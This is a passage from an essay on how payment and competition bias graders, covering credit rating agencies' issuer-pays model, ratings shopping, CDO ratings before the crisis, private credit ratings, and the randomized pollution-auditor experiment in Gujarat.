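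The mark also gives the association some power over its members. The board keeps copies of the films it rates and can check that theatres show the same version. If a distributor adds a scene after getting its rating, the association can revoke the rating or suspend the distributor from the scheme for up to 90 days. The head of the association and the president of the theatre owners decide such cases together.

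But these powers can only stop a film from carrying a rating it didn't receive. They can't correct a rating that was too lenient. A studio whose violent film receives a generous PG-13 has the trademark owner's permission to use that rating, and a parent who disagrees can't use trademark law to have it raised. Only the studio could appeal, and it could only ask for a milder rating, PG.

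## Credit ratings and who pays the grader

Credit ratings are sometimes paid for by the graded firm and sometimes by someone else, unlike film ratings, which the distributor always pays for. The large American agencies sold their ratings to investors for about sixty years, then began charging issuers, the borrowers who issue the bonds. A few small agencies kept charging investors. Researchers can therefore compare one agency's grades before and after it changed payer, or the grades of agencies that have different payers at the same time. Both kinds of study suggest that who pays affects the grades, though researchers disagree about how much of the effect is lenient grading.

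### From investors to issuers

White (2013), in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*, dates the first public bond ratings to 1909, when John Moody published a manual grading the bonds of American railroads. Moody sold the manual to investors, and the firms that became S&P and Fitch did the same when they entered the market. Companies disclosed little about their finances at the time, so investors had good reason to buy ratings.

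A rating is only a few letters long, so a subscriber can easily pass it on to someone who has not paid. By the late 1960s, high-speed photocopiers had made it cheap to share whole manuals. News reports from those years describe agencies struggling to raise enough money from investors.

Meanwhile, issuers had come to need ratings. In 1936 federal regulators barred banks from buying bonds rated below investment grade (below BBB- on S&P's scale) and relied on the agencies' manuals to identify them. State insurance regulators later used ratings in their own rules. A company without a rating could not sell its bonds to some of the largest buyers, so it was willing to pay for one. White thinks photocopying and regulation are the two most likely reasons agencies switched to charging issuers, but notes that nobody has studied the question thoroughly.

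S&P began charging cities and other local governments for ratings in 1968. Moody's began charging companies in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. The danger was obvious from the start, because an issuer could threaten to hire another agency unless it got the grade it wanted. When the New York Times asked in 1968 whether the fees might create a conflict of interest, an S&P vice president said they would not. White adds that an agency could also pressure an issuer to pay by threatening to publish an unfavourable rating the issuer had not asked for.

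### What happened when S&P switched

For four years, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings while S&P still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings on average until July 1974, when S&P began charging issuers too. S&P's ratings then rose until the difference disappeared. A change in the economy should have affected both agencies' ratings, so it is unlikely to explain why S&P's rose relative to Moody's.

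The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up from A to AA. It lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. If S&P had adopted a more lenient method for all bonds, ratings should have risen more evenly.

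Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, gives a more favourable explanation. A company may be more willing to share private information with an agency it has hired, and that information can justify a higher grade. Bonsall found that companies tended to be more profitable later when issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic about them. After agencies switched to being paid by issuers, they also predicted defaults more accurately and earlier, relative to investor-paid agencies.

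If Bonsall is right, the evidence warranted at least some of the higher grades. The rise was concentrated in certain bonds, but this doesn't show whether the grades were lenient, since the issuers with the most to gain from a better grade also had the most reason to share good news. An agency could also learn more from its clients and round up in their favour, yet its ratings might still become more accurate overall. The 1974 switch is good evidence that payment changed the grades, but weaker evidence that it made them dishonest.

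### Investor-paid agencies as a benchmark

Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency funded by subscriptions. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to identify companies at risk of default, even after the researchers accounted for Moody's reluctance to change its ratings often. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking companies by risk.

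Poor ranking is not the same as leniency, however. Moody's and Rapid Ratings also use different methods, so who pays them is only one possible reason for the gap. The gap may also change over time. Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2019), in *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, found that investor-paid agencies' lead over issuer-paid ones shrank after 2002, when a period of regulatory reform began. From then on, each group's rating changes helped to predict the other's. The large agencies had become relatively quicker even though issuers still paid them.

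Other researchers have used Egan-Jones, which long charged only investors, as a benchmark. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, by Badoer, Demiroglu and James, measures overrating by comparing S&P's ratings with those of Egan-Jones. This works only if Egan-Jones is itself free from commercial pressure, and being paid by investors does not guarantee that. In November 2025, Bloomberg's *Egan-Jones Probed by SEC Over Its Credit Ratings Practices* reported that SEC lawyers were looking into whether the firm and some of its executives had exerted improper commercial influence on its ratings. An investigation does not establish wrongdoing, and the firm now does a lot of business in private ratings that clients commission, so the report is weak evidence about its older subscription ratings.

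### Fees for other services

In India, researchers can study how ratings vary with the amount a company pays the agency. Since 2010 the country's securities regulator has required rating agencies to disclose what share of their income from each issuer comes from services other than ratings, such as consulting. Baghai and Becker used these disclosures in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (2015) to compare the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. An agency that sold the company other services rated it 0.3 notches better than its rivals did, where a notch is the step from, say, A to A+. The difference grew with the amount the company paid.

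Baghai and Becker also checked whether the better grades were justified. Among companies with the same grade, those that had bought other services from the agency were more likely to default within a year. If the agency had merely learned more about these companies by advising them, both groups should have defaulted equally often. The difference is direct evidence against Bonsall's explanation, at least for Indian companies that bought these services.

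It is less certain that the consulting work led to the high ratings. A company might give its consulting work to an agency that had already rated it too high by honest mistake, and the agency's consulting clients would then also have better grades and more defaults. Investors would be misled either way, but the grading would be lenient only if the agency deliberately favoured a client or was careless about a good one.

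CRISIL, India's largest rating agency by revenue, earned only 36% of its revenue from ratings in its 2013 financial year. S&P's parent company owned 67% of CRISIL, and Moody's and Fitch also had stakes in Indian agencies.

### Who bears the cost of inflated ratings

Herpfer and Maturana also studied agencies that issuers paid throughout, using 1,988 loans made to 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. Agencies were less likely to downgrade a borrower if the downgrade would raise its interest payments. They also downgraded about 155 days later when the cost of the downgrade was one standard deviation higher.

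Three further results make favouritism the most likely explanation. First, each agency was more reluctant to downgrade a borrower when its own rating set the loan's interest rate. If S&P and Moody's disagreed, the researchers treated the better rating as the one that set the rate. Second, agencies were more reluctant to downgrade when the client was likely to bring in more business. Third, the pattern disappeared in loans whose interest depended on accounting ratios instead of ratings.

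The banks that made the loans seem to have understood the problem. When possible downgrades were one standard deviation more costly on average, banks charged a spread over the benchmark interest rate that was about 6% higher. This partly protected them against late downgrades, which would deprive them of higher interest payments when the borrower got into trouble.

Later buyers, such as mutual funds, seem to have been less careful, because a loan's resale price about a year after it was made reflected less of the risk of an inflated rating. Banks also sold the affected loans sooner. Among loans sold, those with the lowest downgrade costs took about 470 days to get a first price quotation from a dealer, compared with about 200 days for the rest. Only 75 loans in the sample had resale prices, so these results are tentative. If they hold more generally, investors who know little about ratings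 lose the most, and the best-informed banks have little reason to complain because they can sell the loans.

Large penalties had no visible effect on this behaviour. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle a US government case over ratings it gave mortgage securities before the financial crisis, and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017. Herpfer and Maturana found that agencies remained just as reluctant to make costly downgrades after the crisis and after S&P's settlement, but their data ended less than two years after S&P settled and just before Moody's did.

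### Reputation as a calculation

Rating agencies argue that lenient grading would be bad business because it would ruin their reputation. Whether this is true depends on how much an agency could gain from leniency and how likely it is to be caught.

Suppose a grader earns h a year by grading honestly and could gain an extra g once by giving a lenient grade. With probability p, people find out, and the grader loses all its later income. Money that arrives next year is worth only a fraction d of the same amount today. The grader's later income is therefore worth

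dh + d²h + d³h + … = d × h / (1 − d)

and honesty pays if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

g ≤ p × d × h / (1 − d)

If h is 10 and d is 0.9, later income is worth 90. A gain of 5 is then not worth the risk if the chance of exposure is at least 5/90, or about 6%. For a gain of 30, the chance must be at least 30/90, or about 33%. The condition is the same if the grader could take the gain every year until someone caught it.

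Reputation can therefore prevent small favours even when exposure is fairly unlikely, but an unusually profitable client is much harder to refuse. Refusing is harder still when managers think short-term. If d is 0.8, perhaps because they expect to leave within a few years, later income is worth only 40, and a gain of 30 is tempting unless the chance of exposure is at least 75%.

That chance may be low for the best grades, since highly rated borrowers seldom default. When many do default at once, it is usually during a crisis, and the agency can blame the economy.

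The calculation also assumes that exposure destroys the business. If exposure instead costs the grader a quarter of its later income, or 22.5 in the example, it takes a 22% chance of exposure to deter the grader from taking a gain of 5. A gain of 30 is worth taking even if exposure is certain.

The history of the large agencies looks more like this second case. They rated the energy company Enron investment grade until five days before it went bankrupt in 2001, and they kept their dominant position. In 2012, four years after the financial crisis, S&P's ratings business made an operating profit of $850 million, according to White. Its later settlement with the government cost about 19 months of profit at that rate. White argues that financial regulation helped protect the agencies, because banks and insurers had to use the agencies' ratings even if they didn't trust them.

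In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) modelled the reputation argument formally and found that it works only if an agency earns enough of its income from sources other than complex products, such as securities built from mortgages. In the inequality above, ordinary bond ratings would provide most of h, the income the agency risks losing, and complex products would provide g. When complex products become a major source of income, the agency in the model is sometimes too lenient, and it always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough.

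A better reputation leads to worse grading, perhaps because sellers value a good grade most when it comes from a trusted agency, and such an agency has little more trust to gain by being strict. As evidence, Mathis and colleagues point out that the share of subprime mortgage securities with an AAA rating rose over the preceding eight years, even after allowing for other factors. Overconfident forecasts of house prices could also have caused this rise.

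Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, are more optimistic. In their model, reputation is enough to make ratings reflect sound assessments of credit risk, and they reject the common view that the switch to issuer-pays ruined the ratings' value. The two models may each fit different markets. An agency has much less reason to be lenient when it rates thousands of companies that each provide a small share of its income than when it rates a single profitable product during a boom.

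### The case for issuer-pays

The best evidence for issuer-pays is that corporate ratings still distinguish well between safe and risky borrowers. *The credit rating industry* (1994), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that ratings ranked default risk accurately two decades after the switch, although the meaning of a letter grade varied over time and between agencies. S&P's high ranking score for 2024, given earlier, suggests this is still true. Corporate ratings also seem to have become stricter between 1985 and 2009, when issuers were paying for nearly all of them.

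White found no noticeable cases in the 1980s and 1990s of a rating agency giving in to an issuer, and says the agencies were then known as "tough guys". This is only modest evidence of honesty, because raising a good client's rating by 0.3 notches would not have caused a scandal. But it does count against the idea that ratings quickly become useless when issuers pay for them.

Issuer-pays also lets agencies publish their ratings free of charge. Small investors can then see the same grades as large ones, and anyone can compare an agency's grades with what happened later. This makes lenient grading more likely to be exposed, which increases the risk to the agency's reputation. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, describes transparency and reputation as the strengths of the current system. An agency that depends on subscribers has to keep its ratings from everyone else,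 or at least delay publishing them, to get paid.

This advantage disappears when issuer-paid ratings are private, as they increasingly are in private credit. Investor-paid agencies have also struggled to stay in business. In 2013 Egan-Jones was the only SEC-registered agency that charged only investors, according to White. Kroll and Morningstar had each bought an investor-paid agency in 2010 and were moving it towards charging issuers instead.

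Investors do not always want strict grades either. An insurer may be able to hold less capital against a higher-rated bond, and a fund that can buy only investment-grade debt may welcome a generous grade on a bond with a high interest rate. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that such investors, like issuers, want inflated ratings. Someone who owns a bond may also oppose a downgrade because it would lower the bond's price.

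Some experimental evidence suggests that such preferences matter. In *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants acting as raters leaned towards the interests of the investor paying them. The bias was smaller when the company's investors were more sophisticated, which suggests that knowledgeable investors can restrain an investor-paid agency. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the participants did not have a real agency's reputation to lose.

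Lucas also describes a period when issuer-pays should have stopped affecting S&P's ratings. New issues of bonds backed by subprime mortgages fell from $509 billion in 2006 to almost nothing after 2007, so S&P had hardly any new fees to win by keeping its old ratings high. Yet in April 2008 it still gave investment-grade ratings to 96 of the 292 bonds that analysts at the bank UBS expected to lose money, including 24 rated AAA. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill, and that decades of issuer-pays had allowed this because the agency could make money without being good at its job.

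Lucas has a point that removing a bad incentive does not create competence. But the claim that S&P had no commercial reason to delay is too strong. The banks that had sold these bonds were still S&P's clients for other ratings, and admitting large errors could have encouraged lawsuits. Lucas also compares S&P with forecasts drawn partly from his own published work at UBS, although more of the bonds eventually failed than UBS had predicted.

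Economists have also defended issuer-pays on theoretical grounds. In a model by Ahmed, of the Federal Reserve Board, it leads to more efficient outcomes than investor-paid alternatives. This result concerns the whole market, including the benefits of more available information, so it could hold even if some grades were inflated.

### Different results under the same payer

Over 30 years, 1.8% of corporate bonds that Moody's rated A defaulted, compared with 27.2% of A-rated securities backed by mortgages and other loans, according to Treasury & Risk's *big spenders rank higher* (2011). Part of this gap comes from one housing crash that hit many securities at once, but an A clearly did not mean the same thing in the two markets. Issuers paid for the ratings in both, so who paid cannot explain the difference.

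Agencies tend to give higher grades when the graded firm pays them, and the Indian defaults make it hard to attribute all of the difference to better information. In ordinary corporate ratings, the average effect seems to be a fraction of a grade. But knowing who pays is not enough to predict how lenient a particular agency will be, because that also depends on how much one client is worth to it and whether anyone will notice an inaccurate grade. Ratings also might not improve if investors paid, because some investors would press for high grades too.

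US regulation already takes some account of the size of the client. SEC rule 17g-5 forbids an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating requested by a client that provided 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year. The SEC reasoned that such a client could exert substantial influence because losing the client would badly hurt the agency. The rule applies whether the client is an issuer or an investor.

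Egan-Jones expected to cross this limit in 2025 after an insurance company asked it for an unusually large number of ratings. It applied for an exemption, which the SEC (2026) refused in March 2026. The SEC had given Kroll and Morningstar temporary exemptions while they were building their businesses, but Egan-Jones was already well established. Kroll and Morningstar had also published their ratings, while Egan-Jones usually showed its private ratings only to the client. The SEC thought this secrecy could increase the risk of undue influence, because outsiders would struggle to spot a questionable grade.

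## Competition among graders and the choice of grader

Competition normally improves service to customers, but an issuer that pays for its rating may consider a high grade good service. The issuer can usually choose the agency, and it may ask several before deciding.

Competition can raise grades by giving issuers more opportunity to shop for the highest rating. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) distinguishes this from catering, in which an agency itself grades leniently, relaxing its own method to win or keep business. The two often occur together, because an agency has little reason to cater to clients who cannot go elsewhere.

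### How honest graders can produce inflated grades

Suppose three graders assess the same bond, and their errors are independent. Each gives the right grade half the time, one notch too high a quarter of the time, and one notch too low a quarter of the time. If the issuer picks one grader at random and publishes that grader's grade, it will be right on average.

Now suppose the issuer sees all three grades and publishes only the best. That grade is too low only if all three graders err downwards, which happens 1 time in 64. It is too high if at least one errs upwards, which happens 37 times in 64. The published grade is therefore too high by an average of 36/64 of a notch, or about 0.56. The average would be 0.38 notches with two graders and 0.76 with five.

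Shopping also inflates grades more when graders disagree more. If each error were two notches instead of one, the average inflation with three graders would double to 1.13 notches. If all three always made the same error, shopping would add no inflation. The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp developed this idea in a 2009 model. Honest graders usually agree closely about a simple product but can differ widely about a complex one. As Becker and Milbourn summarise the model, greater complexity leads to more shopping and biased published ratings, and competition makes the problem worse.

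Investors could allow for ratings shopping if they knew how many agencies the issuer had asked, but an A rating looks the same whether it was the only rating the issuer got or the best of five.

*Race to the Top* (Wang and Xu, 2015) models catering to issuers as a contest among rating agencies. An issuer pays several agencies a small fee for a preliminary rating, then publishes the highest and pays that agency a larger fee. Inflating a rating improves an agency's chance of winning, but the agency loses some reputation if it wins and the product does worse than its rating implied. In this model, a single agency reports truthfully, and rating inflation grows as more agencies compete.

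The effect of competition reverses if agencies can publish their ratings without the issuer's permission. An agency that inflates its rating then risks its reputation whether or not it wins the fee, and its chance of winning the fee falls as competitors enter. The effect of competition therefore depends largely on whether the issuer can suppress a low rating. Companies that sell ordinary bonds to the American public mostly cannot, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all such bonds, even when the issuer refuses to pay. Sellers of complex securities can avoid a rating more easily by withholding the information an agency would need.

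### What happened when Fitch grew

Becker and Milbourn tested the effect of competition on corporate ratings between 1995 and 2006 by asking whether ratings from S&P and Moody's changed more in industries where Fitch grew more. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, partly because it bought or merged with other agencies. Between the first and second halves of the study period, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in a group covering airlines, shipping, trucking and pipelines.

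They found that the quality of the two older agencies' ratings fell on three measures:

- Level: when Fitch's share was one standard deviation (14 percentage points) higher, ratings rose by the equivalent of one notch for about one company in five. The estimate fell to one in nine when the researchers compared each company with itself over time and allowed for changes in its accounts.
- Bond yields: investors demand higher yields on riskier bonds, so an informative rating should be closely related to the yield. This relationship was about a third weaker when Fitch's share was high than when it was low.
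- Defaults: when Fitch had 13% of the market, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were an estimated 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. When Fitch had 31%, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

If ratings had risen equally for every company, they would have predicted defaults as well as before, so the agencies seem to have favoured some companies over others. Ratings also rose more for heavily indebted companies, which have the most to gain from a better grade. However, the default results rest on only 186 defaults, 40 of them by companies rated investment grade, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

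Fitch did not choose its industries at random, and it might have grown fastest where ratings were already rising for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn found no relationship between Fitch's market share and an industry's profits or borrowing, so an economic boom is an unlikely explanation. Fitch also did not seem to prefer industries where defaults were hard to predict, since accounting data predicted defaults about equally well whether Fitch's share was high or low. The bonds Fitch rated tended to have slightly lower ratings from S&P and Moody's, so the higher average ratings did not come from Fitch attracting the best borrowers.

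The researchers also predicted Fitch's growth from its 1995 market share alone, since it tended to grow faster where it had started small. Events after 1995 could not have affected this prediction. This method gave a larger estimate of the rise in ratings, but the estimate varied so much between versions of the test that the researchers advised against relying on its size.

*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share and found no relationship with the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. This result seriously challenges the claim that competition inflated ratings, though the weaker prediction of defaults would still need an explanation. Wang and Xu's model also gives some reason to doubt the claim, because it implies that competition should reduce rating inflation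 where agencies publish ratings whether or not the issuer wants them.

International evidence is closer to Becker and Milbourn's view. Mingyi Hung, Shiheng Wang and colleagues studied companies in many countries and found that global agencies gave more inflated ratings after losing market power (described in HKUST, 2023). On balance, competition between issuer-paid agencies probably harms corporate ratings somewhat, but it seems to raise grades by well under one notch on average.

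### Where competition helped

A new competitor can improve an existing grader's grades. Griffin and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Han Xia, which found that S&P's corporate ratings improved when it faced competition from Egan-Jones, especially for companies that outsiders found hard to assess. Egan-Jones was then charging investors, so it had less reason than Fitch to compete for issuers by offering high grades. Investors could also compare its ratings with S&P's.

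Competition also made the ratings of insurance companies more informative when S&P entered a market where A.M. Best had been the only agency, according to research that Becker and Milbourn cite. A second agency may do more good than a third, because it gives readers their first chance to compare opinions. A strong insurer may also welcome a strict second grader that can set it apart from weaker insurers with the same grade. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that competition weakens any tendency to inflate ratings to gain market share.

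Good borrowers can also press for accurate grades if they have another way to raise money. Ahmed studied two events that made bank loans more available relative to bonds for certain companies: the 1989 collapse of the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert, which temporarily shut the market for risky bonds, and a 1994 law that made it easier for banks to lend across state lines. Both times, these companies' ratings became more closely related to their bond yields. Ahmed argues that this happened because strong companies would have borrowed from banks if ratings had failed to distinguish them from weak ones. However, the competition was between lenders, and the number of rating agencies did not change.

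Even graders whose main users are financial institutions can inflate their results when a competitor arrives. In South Korea, specialist agencies estimate the market value of bonds for financial institutions, which may prefer high estimates for bonds they already own. Aobdia, Kim and Stice (2024) found in *Economic Consequences of Bias in Fair Value Accounting* that a new agency's entry increased the upward bias in these estimates. The effect was larger for bonds that nobody was trading, which had no recent price to check the estimate against.

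Competition thus weakens an agency's reason to grade strictly by reducing the future income it risks through leniency, but it can also make exposure more likely by giving readers another grade to compare. Exposure seems more likely when the new grader does not depend on the graded firms, or when the existing agency previously had no competitors.

### Mortgage securities before the financial crisis

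The damage from catering was much greater in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which banks built from pools of mortgage securities and other debts. A bank divided each pool into slices (tranches), the safest of which was the last to suffer losses. Rating agencies used models to calculate how much of the pool could go into an AAA tranche. A larger AAA share made the deal more valuable to the bank.

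Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the ratings one agency gave to 916 CDOs with the results of the agency's own model. The agency, which Griffin and colleagues identify as S&P, often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its main model did. In a 2009 version of the study, Griffin and Tang reported that 84% of the adjustments were upward and that the average adjustment added 12.1% of the pool to the AAA tranche. In the fifth of deals where the model allowed the smallest AAA share, the model's share averaged 42.6% and the agency's averaged 69.4%.

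Griffin and Tang found that the adjustments were not explained by factors that might give analysts good reason to depart from a model, such as an unusually experienced manager or extra insurance against losses. CDOs with larger adjustments were also downgraded more severely later, which would be surprising if the adjustments had reflected good information that the model lacked.

Griffin and colleagues then tested whether shopping or catering fitted the evidence better. If agencies were honest and banks only shopped, a tranche with two AAA ratings should have been safer than one with a single AAA rating, because it had satisfied two independent graders. Across 2,790 CDOs, AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. Investors had nevertheless accepted lower yields on the tranches with two ratings.

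Records for 716 deals suggest how this happened. Moody's and S&P's estimates of the chance of default on the same deal differed by 30.3% on average, yet the agencies usually gave AAA ratings to the same tranches. When Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's model did, S&P typically approved one about 7% larger than its own model allowed. Moody's also adjusted upward when S&P's assumptions were more generous, but by less. The agencies did not discuss deals with each other, but a banker could tell one agency what the other was likely to offer.

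Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable CDO. The banker took it to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. This is one person's account, but it fits the statistical pattern. Shopping may still have mattered elsewhere. An earlier study found more downgrades among asset-backed securities with only one rating, as the shopping theory predicts, but its data ended in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades.

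In April 2011 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that inaccurate AAA ratings were a key cause of the financial crisis. It blamed the issuer-pays model and the agencies' competition for market share, and reported that agencies later downgraded to junk over 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007. Falling house prices explain some of those downgrades, so the percentage alone does not measure leniency.

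The Moody's settlement described earlier gives more direct evidence of lenient grading than the S&P settlement. According to the Justice Department, Moody's acknowledged when it settled in 2017 that it had used "a more lenient standard than it had itself published". That is lenient grading by the definition used here, regardless of how the securities later performed. S&P's agreement contained no findings that it had broken the law, its parent company said in a statement reported by National Mortgage Professional's *S&P Announces $1.37 Billion Settlement With U.S. Justice Department* (2015).

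### Private credit and the smaller agencies

Ratings shopping has become a concern again in private credit, where investment funds and insurers lend directly to companies. The market held an estimated $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion in assets at the end of 2024. American insurers want ratings even when they have studied the borrower themselves, because a high rating reduces the capital they must hold and regulators treat an unrated loan as one of the riskiest kinds of loan. Many use private letter ratings, which only the borrower and selected investors can see.

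The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates American state insurance regulators, has an office that grades securities. In a 2024 report, the NAIC found that private letter ratings averaged 2.7 notches higher than the office's grades. The gap was 3 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones. Of the 109 securities that moved from the office's grade to a private letter rating in 2023, 80% got a better grade and 4% got a worse one. In eight cases the grade rose by at least six notches, each time based on a small agency's rating.

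Shopping alone would produce some of this gap, because an insurer is most likely to pay for another opinion when it thinks the first was too harsh, and the NAIC's office may sometimes be wrong. But honest errors would have to be several times larger than in the example above to produce an average gap of nearly three notches. The agencies more likely used a milder standard, although we can't tell from the gap whether they did so to win business.

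Fitch and Kroll quarrelled publicly over the report in May 2025, according to Financial Times articles reprinted in Scope Ratings' *ESMA Call for Evidence* (2026). Fitch used the report to question the ratings given by Kroll and other small agencies. Kroll called the research "statistically unsound" and accused Fitch of misleading investors to gain market share. The NAIC then withdrew the report for "further editorial work", but Fitch stood by its criticism and said that earlier NAIC studies had reached similar conclusions. Fitch gave more private letter ratings than S&P or Moody's, so both sides had a commercial interest in the dispute. Scope, the European rating agency that submitted the articles to a regulator, also competes with these agencies.

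Egan-Jones attracted the most criticism, partly because it issued more than 3,600 ratings in 2024 with about 20 analysts. The firm replied that its public ratings for 1,170 issuers were, on average, within 0.19 notches of another major agency's. That is good evidence about those issuers but little evidence about private ratings, which outsiders can't compare. Egan-Jones also said that far fewer of its privately rated borrowers had defaulted than their ratings implied, but this is hard for outsiders to check for the same reason.

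HR Ratings, another small agency, told the Financial Times that its appeal included speed, price and a less "punitive" approach to small companies. Large agencies may be too harsh on small borrowers, and if so, a new competitor could make ratings more accurate. But the same pitch would also attract borrowers who just wanted a higher grade. Without published ratings and a record of defaults, investors cannot tell whether the new agency is more accurate or only more lenient.

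Supervisors have responded mainly by limiting how insurers may use these ratings. Bermuda, where many insurers hold their reserves, removed Egan-Jones from its list of recognised agencies in January 2026. In April, the Bank of England's head of insurance supervision said that British insurers could use private ratings to inform their own internal ratings but not to replace them. As described earlier, the SEC also refused that year to expand Egan-Jones's registration or exempt it from the limit on large clients, but it did not decide whether the firm's private ratings were too high.

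European Union rules on rating agencies do not cover private ratings. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) asked for evidence by the end of May 2026 on whether the secrecy of these ratings weakens the checks investors would otherwise make. Kroll's chief rating officer said the firm would welcome full regulation and used the same methods for private and public ratings. Some lenders were much less willing to publish their ratings. One British insurer told the news service 9fin that private ratings were "often very generous" and that publication could expose lenders to scrutiny their ratings might not withstand.

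### Letting a neutral board choose

Publishing every rating would make ratings shopping easier to see, but issuers could still reward the most generous agency with more work. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to stop this for complex securities such as CDOs. A board supervised by the SEC would have chosen the agency for each security's first rating. The issuer would still have paid for that rating and could have bought more, but investors would always have had at least one rating from an agency the issuer had not chosen.

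The final Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law passed that July, required the SEC to study the idea first and allowed it to choose an alternative. The SEC's staff published the study in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion between supporters and critics. The SEC held one in May 2013 but never created a board, and it did not give one decisive reason. Critics had warned that investors might treat an assigned agency as approved by the government, that a board would struggle to judge which agencies were competent, and that guaranteed work would weaken agencies' incentive to do it well.

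If a board assigned securities to agencies at random, an agency would gain nothing by pleasing issuers, but it would also gain nothing by hiring better analysts. In Wang and Xu's model, agencies paid by a third party all report truthfully, but this only means that each gives its best estimate from the information it has. An agency could give such an estimate after doing very little research.

A board could instead give more work to agencies with accurate records. This would restore a reason to be careful, but accuracy is slow to measure because many corporate bonds mature ten or twenty years after agencies first rate them. During a boom, few borrowers default, so a careless agency looks as good as a careful one. Agencies might also copy one another to avoid standing out. And if the board had much discretion, agencies would have reason to lobby it, so some of the pressure would move from the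 issuers to the board.

Assigning graders should work better where someone can check their grades soon afterward. This is rarely possible for bond ratings, but it is possible for pollution measurements, and researchers in India have tested random assignment of the auditors who make them.

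## Experiments and field studies on how auditors are paid, chosen and checked

Rating schemes in film, credit, organic food, video games and cybersecurity usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference affected the grades. Researchers have been better able to isolate causes in other kinds of inspection. In India, they changed the rules for pollution auditors at half of a group of factories. In vehicle testing and checks on factory working conditions, they could measure the effect of one feature while holding many others fixed.

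### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly pollution audits of many high-polluting factories since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution regulator. The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports.

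The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit by a private firm. A random 240 of them kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

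- Choice: they assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Payment: the auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
- Back-checks: engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not when.
- Accuracy pay: in the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

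Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the honesty of auditors in both groups.

### False reports and real emissions

Under the old system, auditors' readings for particulates (soot and dust) bunched just below the legal limit. Auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but back-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while back-checks found that 59% did. The back-checks also found more very clean factories than auditors had reported. Auditors have no obvious reason to hide an excellent result from a client, so some had probably measured nothing and written down a passing number.

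Advance notice of audits could explain some of the gap, since factories could have run their filters harder on audit days, whereas the back-checks were a surprise. But it is unlikely to have pushed so many readings into the same narrow band. It also cannot easily explain why the new system produced more honest reports, because factories in both groups knew their audit dates.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-checks.

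Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at those in the comparison group. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The reductions were mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

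The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, since an accurate report put a very dirty factory at much greater risk of severe punishment than one slightly over the limit. When a factory exceeded the limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. At more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

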